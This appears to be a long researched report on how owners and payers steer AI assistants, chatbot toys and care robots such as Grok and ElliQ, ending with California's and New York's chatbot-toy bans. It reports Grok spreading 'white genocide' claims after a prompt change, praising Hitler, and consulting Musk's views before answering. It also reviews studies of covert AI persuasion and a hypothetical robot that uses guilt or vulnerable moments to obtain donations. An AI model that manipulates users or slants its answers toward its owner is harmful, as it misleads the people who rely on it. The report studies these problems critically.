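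Emily Goodacre, who worked on Cambridge's study of Gabbo, suggested a better remedy for this case. She told Spichak that packaging should name a toy's language model and describe its training data and guardrails, much as food labels list nutrients. A parent or retailer who saw "DeepSeek" on Miiloo's box could look up how that model answers questions about China. But a maker can change the model after selling the toy, so the app would also have to name the model and update the name whenever the maker switches.

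## Grok and the views of an assistant's owner

Grok, which is unrelated to Curio's toy rocket, is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can talk to it in Tesla cars and in an app, where it also takes the form of animated companions. On Musk's social network X, anyone can call it into a public conversation. Miiloo's answers about Taiwan probably came from rules that a government imposes on model developers. No law required xAI to give Grok particular politics, but Musk has strong opinions and posts them often. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* describes his efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy.

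### What happened in 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that someone is trying to exterminate the country's white population. It raised the subject in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted similar claims.

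xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement, which IT-Online quoted. xAI did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that this person had got round the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

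The May change was probably not part of a planned campaign, because a careful propagandist would have avoided bringing up South Africa in an answer about baseball. But xAI has published no evidence about who made that change. Both changes suited Musk's opinions or reputation, and users received the same replies whether or not he had approved them.

In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X, and xAI reversed its prompt changes, as The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, reported. xAI later blamed a code update, which it said had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The published prompt had therefore shown outsiders a suspicious instruction, but not the code update that xAI blamed.

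The next problem arose without any instruction about Musk. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model first searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reported a count by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, who found that 54 of the 64 citations in one such answer concerned Musk's views. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reported that Grok's displayed reasoning included the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

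xAI's explanation was that the model, when asked for an opinion, reasoned that it had none of its own and looked for what its company or Musk thought. This is plausible, because the published prompt contained no instruction to consult him. xAI added a passage on how to handle subjective questions and said the searches had stopped, according to The Decoder (2025). If xAI's account is right, an assistant can adopt its owner's opinions without anyone asking it to.

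### How Grok answered before the 2026 elections

By October 2026 the company was called SpaceXAI and its model was Grok 4.7. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, and told them to give one name without hedging. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times per race.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) also reported a figure of 97 per cent for GPT picking Democrats. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), by the Taiwanese journalist Lin, explained that these percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates. Across all 1,437 answers from each model, Grok named a Republican 66 per cent of the time and GPT named a Democrat 75 per cent of the time.

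Grok's choices seem to depend heavily on what it reads. With web search turned off and the candidates listed, it refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. That test changed two things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of searching. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Grok drew on conservative sources, and that some of its requests contained extra instructions users could not see. Such instructions may be harmless, but they mean a published prompt may be incomplete.

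The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the question. According to Sizov (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test used the developer version and did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. That is a fair point about ChatGPT, but it is less reassuring about toys and companions, because their makers pay to use the developer version. Parikh also used simple tricks to get the apps to name candidates, and the results were largely similar.

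### Changing a prompt and changing a model

A company can edit a system prompt in minutes, and the new text precedes every conversation in the service that uses it. Someone who has talked to an assistant every day for a year receives no notice. Its name, voice and memories of her stay the same, so she keeps the trust she formed under the old instructions. The May change reached only the bot on X, but the same method would work for an animated companion or an assistant in a car.

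A prompt change leaves a readable record, so staff can find the exact sentence, see when it appeared and remove it. Outsiders can do some of this if the company publishes its prompt accurately and in full.

Training leaves no such sentence, so outsiders have to compare how the old and new versions answer the same questions. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) made a comparison of this kind and found that 18 models preferred the Democratic presidential nominee in a simulated vote, and that the preference was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. This does not show that any developer wanted the preference.

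### How far one conversation moves an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments compared people whose model was told to argue for a set position with people who had no persuasive conversation.

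The chats averaged nine minutes. Grok-3 moved opinion by about 9 points, and the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved it by nearly 12. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Supplying facts persuaded people more than telling stories or appealing to their moral values. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Training models to persuade also increased the effect, especially for smaller models. But more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when instructed to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

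The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since one model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information. An owner could therefore influence people with true claims that all favour one side.

These models were instructed to persuade. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead gave GPT-3.5 a hidden liberal or conservative identity and instructions on how to treat particular topics. The 299 American participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, discussed obscure policies with the model and divided a city's spare funds among four services. Each used a liberal, conservative or neutral version without knowing which.

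Compared with their own first budgets, Democrats who consulted the conservative model gave education 5.7 percentage points less and veterans' services 5.5 points more, while Republicans who consulted the liberal model gave public safety 6.6 points less and education 5 points more. The biased models used persuasion techniques similar to the neutral model's but emphasised different matters, such as security or fairness.

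About 54 per cent of the people with a biased model recognised the bias, and their opinions appeared to shift as much as everyone else's. This is weak evidence that awareness gives no protection, because the groups were small and the study did not randomly assign who noticed the bias. The city was also imaginary, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the chats. Nearly half of the participants had asked the model what it thought of their budget, which means much of the influence came when people wanted advice.

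### Against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had good reason to try hard. The researchers offered cash prizes of up to £1,000 and let champion debaters choose the ten British policy issues and research them in advance.

| Persuader | Change in agreement just after the chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
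| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 points |

Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A single conversation with an AI can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months.

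The result for the slowed-down AI matters for devices that speak. Unrestricted, the AI averaged 294 words per reply, about two minutes of speech at an ordinary pace, while the debaters averaged 54. A car or a talking companion that kept its replies to a bearable length would lose much of this advantage, though it might still match a coached champion debater. The experiments used only text, so they could not measure the effect of a voice.

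### Eight weeks under a hidden instruction

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the conversations. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users choose the topics. They built a chatbot, recruited American voters and had them use it for four weeks. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Then, in August 2026, they secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some of the 3,160 participants.

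For the next eight weeks, the altered chatbot argued against each person's earlier view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was meant to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. Other participants kept the unaltered chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.49. In a vote on a ballot measure, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views, so they would expect even less movement on a polarised one.

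Part of the reason was that four in ten participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But limited exposure does not explain everything, since the estimated effect on people who did hear the argument was only about 0.09 points. The relevant passages had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

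This is the best evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' views with a few lines of text. But Velez and colleagues tested only one restrained prompt and did not train the model to persuade, and a bolder company could make it argue for longer. Their result is also less reassuring about shopping than about politics, because people rarely ask a chatbot about basic income, while every request for a product gives it a chance to influence them.

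### Does a warm relationship add to the effect?

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people decide on a risk budget for an imaginary flood barrier. Experts recommended the budget, and an assistant then argued against it. The assistant was less persuasive than a neutral version when it added greetings, praise and emojis, or when it explained things in terms of the person's job or hobbies. When it did both, it was as persuasive as the neutral version, but no more so. With every version, most people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

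Emojis are a poor substitute for months of companionship, and longer studies give only limited evidence of its effects. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues gave 110 people who already had AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions, which suggests that people can form such a bond quickly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from a model every day for five days, and those with a personalised model differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. Those differences could give a controller more chances to influence users, but neither study shows that people adopted a companion's political opinions.

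Velez and colleagues came closest to testing whether a long friendship makes an assistant more persuasive. The hidden instruction had a larger effect on people who already trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations) than on others (0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the idea is reasonable but unproven. None of these studies included children, who sometimes respond to robots differently from adults.

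### The owner's defence

Musk can reply that he is correcting a bias others introduced. On 1 December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance accused the creators of nearly every major AI model of building progressive and secular views into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that the one owner "who's been caught doing it" seemed exempt from the charge.

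Vance's complaint has some basis. Brookings, a Washington research institute, found that chatbots had historically leaned liberal, sometimes by design. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning bias. Many models could take a more neutral stance when instructed to, and more users trusted the more neutral versions. An owner who adds a political instruction may therefore be making an assistant fairer.

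If Musk's company were only correcting a bias, Grok's answers should have moved towards the middle. The evidence on whether they did conflicts. Vetto, a company that tests AI models, ranked Grok 4.3 first for political neutrality in long conversations, with a pass rate of 72 per cent against 57 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8. AI judges decided the scores, and they may be biased themselves. Yet when Convovo made the later Grok 4.7 choose, it leaned almost as far towards Republicans as GPT leaned towards Democrats. Both results can hold, because a model can discuss both sides politely for thirty messages and still favour one side when a user asks for a decision.

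Users who notice the slant and mind it can also choose another assistant, which limits an owner's power. In the eight-week experiment, people with the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

### Whether anyone would have noticed a subtler slant

People quickly noticed the 2025 episodes because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations and, two months later, displayed its searches for Musk's posts. A more careful owner could limit an instruction to relevant questions and hide the model's reasoning. Velez and colleagues did something similar by having a second model screen the arguments and using software to remove closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

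Even so, their participants were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The difference was only 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the participants knew they were in a study that might include persuasive material. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants found a chatbot built to shift their moral judgements about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. Ordinary users would probably have missed a subtle version of the May change, or suspected it without being able to prove it.

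Auditors would have a better chance of detecting a hidden instruction, because it has to affect the answers to influence anyone. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask chatbots the same questions repeatedly and check whether the answers become more political. The auditors would have to test the companions and the car assistant as well as the main app, since each can run on its own prompt.

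## Care robots paid for by governments and insurers

ElliQ is a table-top companion robot for older people living alone. Its Israeli maker, Intuition Robotics, openly wants to influence the people who use it. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the company's code of ethics, which describes the robot's power to "proactively promote and drive human behavior change". The company promises to use that power for the user's wellbeing and never to exploit the relationship to sell her things. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, and one of them is its chief executive, Dor Skuler.

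### What ElliQ and Hyodol do

ElliQ is a faceless robot that looks like a desk lamp and has a touch screen beside it. It detects when someone is near and can start a conversation without a command. It reminds people about medicines and appointments, encourages them to drink water and move about, tells jokes and sets up video calls. It can also tell a carer that the user feels unwell.

South Korea's Hyodol is a soft doll shaped like a small child. Its name comes from the Korean word for devotion to one's parents. Local governments give the doll to older people who live alone. It talks, responds to touch, reminds them about meals and medicine, and can alert care workers if its sensor detects no movement for a long time.

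The two makers gave their robots very different characters. Intuition Robotics promises that ElliQ will never pass itself off as human and will correct a user who seems confused about this. Hyodol does not pretend to be a real child either, but it resembles a grandchild, so its reminders draw on family feeling in a way that those from the lamp-like ElliQ cannot. Some people would find the doll comforting and others humiliating. Research offers little guidance on how Koreans see it, because the 43 publications reviewed in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) came from authors in North America and Western Europe.

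### Who pays and what they want

New York State's Office for the Aging began its ElliQ pilot in 2022. By 2024 the programme was a regular budget item, at about $700,000 a year, according to West Hawaii Today's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). If that budget covers the 834 robots the state planned to hand out, each costs about $840 a year. That $840 would buy about half an hour a week of a home aide's time, assuming a rate of $30 an hour.

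Health insurers pay for ElliQ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* reported that the robot's maker works with private Medicare Advantage plans and that Washington State now covers ElliQ through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Users there pay nothing and can return it at any time.

The older person typically wants to have company and stay in her own home. Her family wants to know she is safe. The agency hopes to keep her out of a nursing home, which would cost far more, and the insurer wants her to follow her care plan. Intuition Robotics needs agencies and insurers to renew their contracts, so it needs evidence that clients use and like the robot. One clear advantage over Alexa's business model is that a company paid from care budgets has less need to sell advertising.

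The goals of controllers and users often coincide. Fortune (2023) interviewed a New York widow, Elicati, who wondered whether she could have got through the months after her husband's death without ElliQ. When she fell at home, the robot heard her call out and phoned a neighbour, then her daughter.

### Where their interests part

| Possible conflict | What is on record | What nobody has documented |
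|---|---|---|
| A confided symptom reaches the family | The privacy policy allows some sharing without prior authorisation | Sharing against a user's wishes |
| Other people set the robot's goals | Carers can propose goals, and clinicians can set some | A goal that a user opposed |
| The robot urges a cheaper service | Payers hope to save staff time | ElliQ steering anyone to a cheaper service |
| The robot replaces human contact | An insurer values it because staff lack time to call | Visits or calls cut because of ElliQ |
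| The user stays at home instead of moving near family | One user cancelled a planned move | ElliQ urging her to stay |
| The robot recommends products | The privacy policy allows suggestions of health products | Such a suggestion |

The user who cancelled her move was Jan Worrell, who lived alone on the Washington coast. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot?* (2023) reported that ElliQ and a medical-alert watch had made her confident enough to give up her deposit on an assisted-living home near her daughter in Oregon. Saslow's *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (2026) describes her still living at home at 85. She wanted to stay, and her choice probably suited the state's budget too. But it also meant living further from her daughter, a loss that counting her chats with the robot would not measure.

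Worrell's son worried that the company was collecting data on everything in the room, including when she slept. A user might well tell ElliQ about dizzy spells that she is hiding from a daughter who wants her to move into a home. In guidance for New York case managers, Intuition Robotics says that ElliQ asks the client whether to send updates to a contact and, if she agrees, sends them from then on. Her consent can therefore cover symptoms she develops later. Berzuk and colleagues cite a study in which a robot persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own, so a companion robot that seems warm may also lead a user to reveal things she would not have told a nurse.

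Intuition Robotics promises in its code of ethics to share data only with "explicit and specific permission". Under its *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), however, using the robot counts as agreeing to the policy, and the company may give a user's relatives health information relevant to their part in her care without her prior authorisation. The policy also states that ElliQ is not subject to HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, but that the company tries to follow HIPAA's rules voluntarily. The guidance for case managers simply calls the company "HIPAA compliant".

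Steering people towards a cheaper service would be harder to notice. In the earlier u + λr formula, r can stand for the money the insurer saves. If the insurer sets λ high enough, the robot would suggest an exercise video even when a physiotherapist's visit would help the user slightly more. The user would get a decent video and might never learn that she could have had a visit.

In a testimonial in Intuition Robotics' *The AI companion for happier, healthier aging*, a manager at the insurer MetroPlus Health says that care managers do not always have time to call members regularly, whereas ElliQ is there every day "reinforcing the care plan". This suggests how a robot could stand in for people. The robot is a gain if nobody was going to call anyway, but an agency whose clients report feeling less lonely has less reason to hire someone who would call. Intuition Robotics says that ElliQ encourages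 contact with other people and limits how often it approaches the user each day. Yet the company advertises the number of daily interactions with the robot, which does not show whether users still see their friends.

### What the 95 per cent figure means

In August 2023 New York announced that ElliQ had achieved a "95% reduction in loneliness" in a pilot with more than 800 people, according to ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023). The Office for the Aging, which paid for the robots, ran the pilot with their maker, Intuition Robotics, so both had an interest in a good result.

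The figure almost certainly means that 95 per cent of respondents reported some reduction in loneliness, which is how the company usually puts it. If 100 people start at 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale and 95 of them improve by five points, the average falls by about 8 per cent, to just over 55. A 95 per cent reduction would bring the average to 3.

The figure is also based on fewer people than the announcement suggests. Fortune reported in late September 2023 that just over 300 New Yorkers had received the robot. Small (2026), in *She Makes Me Laugh*, adds that the result covers only people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days. This leaves out anyone who disliked it and stopped sooner. If 30 of every 100 recipients had done so, 95 per cent of the remaining 70 would be only about two-thirds of all recipients.

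There is no sign of a comparison group. People often accept help when they are loneliest, perhaps after a death, and some would have felt better months later without a robot. Others may have answered favourably because they wanted to keep a free device. New York could have dealt with much of this by delivering the robots in random order. Comparing the first 300 users with the roughly 530 people still waiting would have given the state about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of lonely people from 50 to 40 per cent.

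Washington's pilot has similar weaknesses. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) cites a report by the Olympic Area Agency on Aging, a local public body, that covers people still taking part in the pilot. Again, 95 per cent reported less loneliness, but only 43 per cent "noted feeling safer, less lonely, and less anxious" because of ElliQ. The second question may have asked about three feelings at once, or users may have credited the robot less when they answered in their own words.

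Participants averaged 60 interactions a day with ElliQ, or about 22,000 a year, and 275 health and wellness activities a year. An activity may involve many exchanges, but most of the interactions were probably small talk, reminders and requests for music. These may be what a lonely person wants, but they are weak evidence that the robot changes health behaviour. The interaction count also partly measures how often ElliQ speaks, because it starts conversations itself.

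A more independent study is only now starting. In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. Its lead researcher, Melissa Morrow, said that if the robot does not fit into someone's life, "that is a finding too". The announcement, Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), mentions no comparison group and already repeats the maker's 95 per cent figure as proof of effectiveness. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether ElliQ reduces loneliness, and Berlinger and colleagues note that there are no long-term data yet on older people's use of AI tools.

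### Whether a robot may nudge its owner towards kindness

ElliQ's makers want it to benefit the person it influences. In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin ask whether a companion robot may also influence its owner for the good of other people. Their example is a robot that encourages its owner to feel empathy and give to charity. It might suggest a heart charity to someone with heart disease in the family, then look sad if she declined or happy if she gave.

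They see real benefits, since robots might foster empathy, as pets arguably do in children, and more empathy could make people treat one another better. They doubt that the robots of their day could change anyone's character, but think short-term changes in behaviour are quite achievable. The experiments in which a scolding robot cat got people to save electricity support this.

Borenstein and Arkin do not conclude that designers should build such robots. They list ten questions for judging a nudge, including whether the person is aware of it, can avoid it, would consider the result beneficial, and is especially vulnerable. They also ask who has the authority to choose the good cause. But they offer no rule for weighing the answers, and some of their examples would do badly on these questions. For instance, they observe that a robot that could detect a "vulnerable moment" would be more likely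 to get a donation, but choosing the moment when someone is least able to refuse is manipulation, even if the money goes to a children's hospital.

A stricter view is that this kind of influence requires the user's informed consent. Berzuk and colleagues take consent seriously but doubt that knowledge protects users, and that doubt applies here too, because people may be unable to resist the social instincts a robot triggers. Taken to its limit, this argument would mean that Elicati should not have a companion she valued. But people knowingly hire fitness coaches to push them, even though they can't predict or resist every trick the coach will use. They consent to a goal and a general method, and can dismiss the coach.

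### A user with early dementia

Intuition Robotics advises New York case managers to choose ElliQ clients without major cognitive impairments, but a client could develop early-stage dementia after living with the robot for two years. Washington's programme also covers adults with intellectual disabilities, who may need help to understand what they are agreeing to.

A robot that reminds a user with memory loss to take her blood-pressure pill does well on most of Borenstein and Arkin's questions, because the reminder is open, supplies a fact she has forgotten, and helps her in a way she would agree with. A robot that looks sad when she declines to donate does badly, because it works through guilt and mainly benefits someone else. Borenstein and Arkin also worry about users who donate more than they can afford. Memory loss makes that much more likely, since she might forget yesterday's gift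 and give again today. ElliQ cannot access or manage financial data even if the user asks, which protects her better than a promise of good intentions would.

Their questions help less with cases in between. If ElliQ told her that her daughter would worry if she skipped her walk, that might be true and the walk might be good for her, but the robot would be using her love for her daughter to get her to go.

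Consent is difficult when a user's memory is failing. In the morning she may understand that the robot will remind her to take her pills and tell her daughter if she feels ill, but by the afternoon she may have forgotten the conversation. If she could have the robot only while she understood and remembered the arrangement, she would lose the reminders when she needed them most. Relying on consent she gave two years ago would keep the reminders, but she may not have foreseen that the robot would one day report her confusion.

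Someone else can consent for her, but that person has their own interests. Under its privacy policy, Intuition Robotics generally treats anyone with legal authority over a user's health decisions as it would treat the user when handling her health information. If the daughter who wants her mother to move has that authority, she could learn things her mother told the robot and wanted to keep from her.

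A user can still change the robot's goals after she loses the ability to give full consent. She can tell that she is tired of hearing about exercise even if she doesn't understand persuasion or remember signing anything. According to Berlinger and colleagues, ElliQ negotiates wellness goals with the user and needs her agreement before promoting a goal that a carer suggests. Clinicians she has connected to the robot can set medication and appointment reminders themselves.

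That exception makes sense for her, because she might cancel a reminder when she wrongly believes she has already taken the pill. The robot should accept her refusal of a walk, game or conversation at once. If she refuses a medicine reminder, it could instead alert a person she chose while she was well.

### Good intentions, consent or control

Good intentions are the weakest justification for this influence. New York's officials can want to relieve loneliness and still be wrong about whether the robot does so, or fail to notice that it has made a client's isolation easier to ignore. Their good intentions also don't give the user a way to correct them.

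Consent matters most when a mistake cannot be undone. Once ElliQ has told a daughter about her mother's dizzy spells, the mother cannot take that back by changing the settings. The robot should therefore ask the user before sharing each new kind of information, even if the user agreed to general updates long ago.

The user's power to change the device's goals is the most useful safeguard for the daily reminders and suggestions. It lets her correct errors that neither she nor the agency foresaw, and the agency can learn from her refusals which goals are its own and not hers. But she can only change goals she knows about, so an insurer's preference for the exercise video would remain after every adjustment she made, unless the insurer had to tell her what it had asked the robot to promote. As her dementia advances, someone else will have to make the adjustments, and it should not be whoever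 saves money when she stays at home without visitors.

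## California's ban on chatbot toys and the laws beside it

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 867, a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots. Because the law bans a type of product, nobody has to prove what a toy's controller intended. Investigators never managed to prove this when the My Friend Cayla doll praised Disney. The ban covers only toys. Other laws deal with hidden advertising, manipulation and chatbots for minors, but most require proof of payment, harm or deception.

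### What SB 867 forbids

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), is under 800 words and consists mostly of definitions. It defines a toy as any physical product that a company designs, markets or makes for children under 16 to play with. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. This definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can only discuss their game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

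Gabbo and Miiloo would fit these definitions easily. Miko's lawyers might argue that Miko 3 cannot sustain a relationship because it forgets a child's favourite colour within seconds, but a court would probably reject that argument because the robot comes with a card that begins "Dear best buddy". Cayla probably would not have met the definitions, because it chose its personal remarks from a fixed list and did not adapt them to the child.

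The law forbids anyone to make, sell or exchange such a toy, to hold one for sale, or to offer one to a retailer. It doesn't forbid owning one, as Germany's ban on Cayla did. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Giella, and expires on 1 January 2031. Shops could lawfully sell chatbot toys for Christmas 2026, and a toy bought that December could keep talking throughout the four-year ban. Its maker could also keep changing its instructions, because SB 867 regulates the sale of the toy and not the service behind it.

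SB 867 uses the same enforcement provisions as SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots. Under that law, anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). That $1,000 is about ten times the price of a $99 toy bear. If 5,000 buyers sued together and a court treated each sale as a separate violation, the seller could owe $5 million.

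SB 867 does not assign any state agency to look for violations, although prosecutors could probably use California's general law against unlawful business practices. Leaving enforcement to families would work badly against subtle influence, which they would rarely know about, but it works better for a ban because a parent can tell from the box that a toy contains a chatbot.

### How the age limit changed

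In March, Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objected to an amendment that widened the bill's definition of a toy to cover products for anyone under 18. The Senate passed the bill with that age limit 39–0, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, and the limit was still 18 when an Assembly committee considered the bill in June. By the end of August, it had been lowered to 16. The Assembly approved that version 74–1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, and the Senate accepted the changes 39–0.

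Few companies make toys for 17-year-olds, so two other changes to the definition probably matter more. The June text defined a toy as a product "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play. The final text adds "marketed", which makes it harder for a seller to escape the ban with a false age label. Many listings for AI toys said "for kids 3+" in the title but gave an age range of 16 to 18 in their settings, according to *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026), a press release from the campaign group Fairplay.

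The final text also says "physical product", which takes tutoring apps and learning websites out of the ban.

### The case for a pause

Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 867, told the Assembly committee that companion chatbots use engagement, memory and persuasion to build relationships. It added that young children may trust and follow a system's recommendations even when the recommendations are wrong. This argument comes closer than any other made for the bill to the problem of a toy that serves its controller's goals over the child's. Experiments on children and robots only partly support it, because errors made older children sceptical and many children scolded Cayla for its bad advice.

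Children Now's *SB 867*, a summary of the bill, makes the stronger point that software updates can change a toy's behaviour after a family has bought it. A laboratory therefore cannot test what a chatbot toy will say after next month's update, although it can test one wooden train for lead and be fairly sure about the next thousand.

The most serious harm that SB 867's supporters cite involved an app, not a toy. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on Character.ai, which the bill would not have affected. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on the same day, is more relevant to his case because it limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

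California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics argued that children should not be the testing ground for these products. This is a good argument for waiting, because a child loses little by going four years without a chatbot toy, and the effects of growing up with one might take longer than that to appear.

A pause is useful only if someone uses the time, though, and SB 867 requires neither a study nor a safety standard. It also bans manufacturing the toys, with no exception for research. On a plain reading, a California university could not build a talking toy and test it with 30 children, which is the kind of experiment that would show whether the ban is necessary.

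### The objections

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected to the ban on several grounds, including that legislators would be no closer to a regulatory framework when it expired. That is likely, because the ban does not require any research.

It also objected that the ban treats a toy with good filters and parental controls the same as a toy with none, so manufacturers have no reason to compete on safety. This holds for sales in California until 2031. But manufacturers can still sell in most other states, where a scandal would hurt them, and those that hope to return to California have reason to show their toys are safe.

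Reason would prefer the state to identify specific hazards and set standards for them, as it does for other toys. This would work for some kinds of influence. A standard could forbid a toy from protesting when a child says goodbye, or from mentioning a brand before the child does, and a laboratory could test both with a few hundred recorded sentences. It would be much harder to write a standard against a slight slant in how a toy discusses history.

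The ban's earlier text was more open to the claim that it would deny children useful products. Reason was worried about tutoring tools and learning platforms, but most of these are software, which the final definition excludes. Physical learning robots are a harder case. Miko calls its product "an educational robot", and the study of robot tutors that Andriella and colleagues cite suggests that a physical robot can help people learn. Families who wanted such a robot will lose something. But a robot can teach without calling itself a child's best friend, and a maker that removed the friendship features could argue that its product was no longer a companion chatbot.

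Two business groups were more concerned about lawsuits. The Civil Justice Association of California said the definition of a toy was too vague and would encourage disputes. Its objection is reasonable for robot pets, which companies sell to both adults and children. The California Retailers Association wanted retailers to be liable only if they knew a product broke the law, but the legislature did not add the word "knowingly". This is hard on a small shop whose supplier has misdescribed a toy, but a knowledge requirement would have given large online marketplaces a reason not to check what their sellers were offering.

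### New York's two laws

New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban. Governor Kathy Hochul said that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and engaging in explicit talk (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). Politicians rarely complain that these toys plant ideas, since most of the public debate has been about sex and knives.

The New York ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under and starts on 22 February 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), as printed in March, has the attorney general enforce the ban and allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. It does not require proof that anyone has been injured, so the state can act even if no family has noticed a problem.

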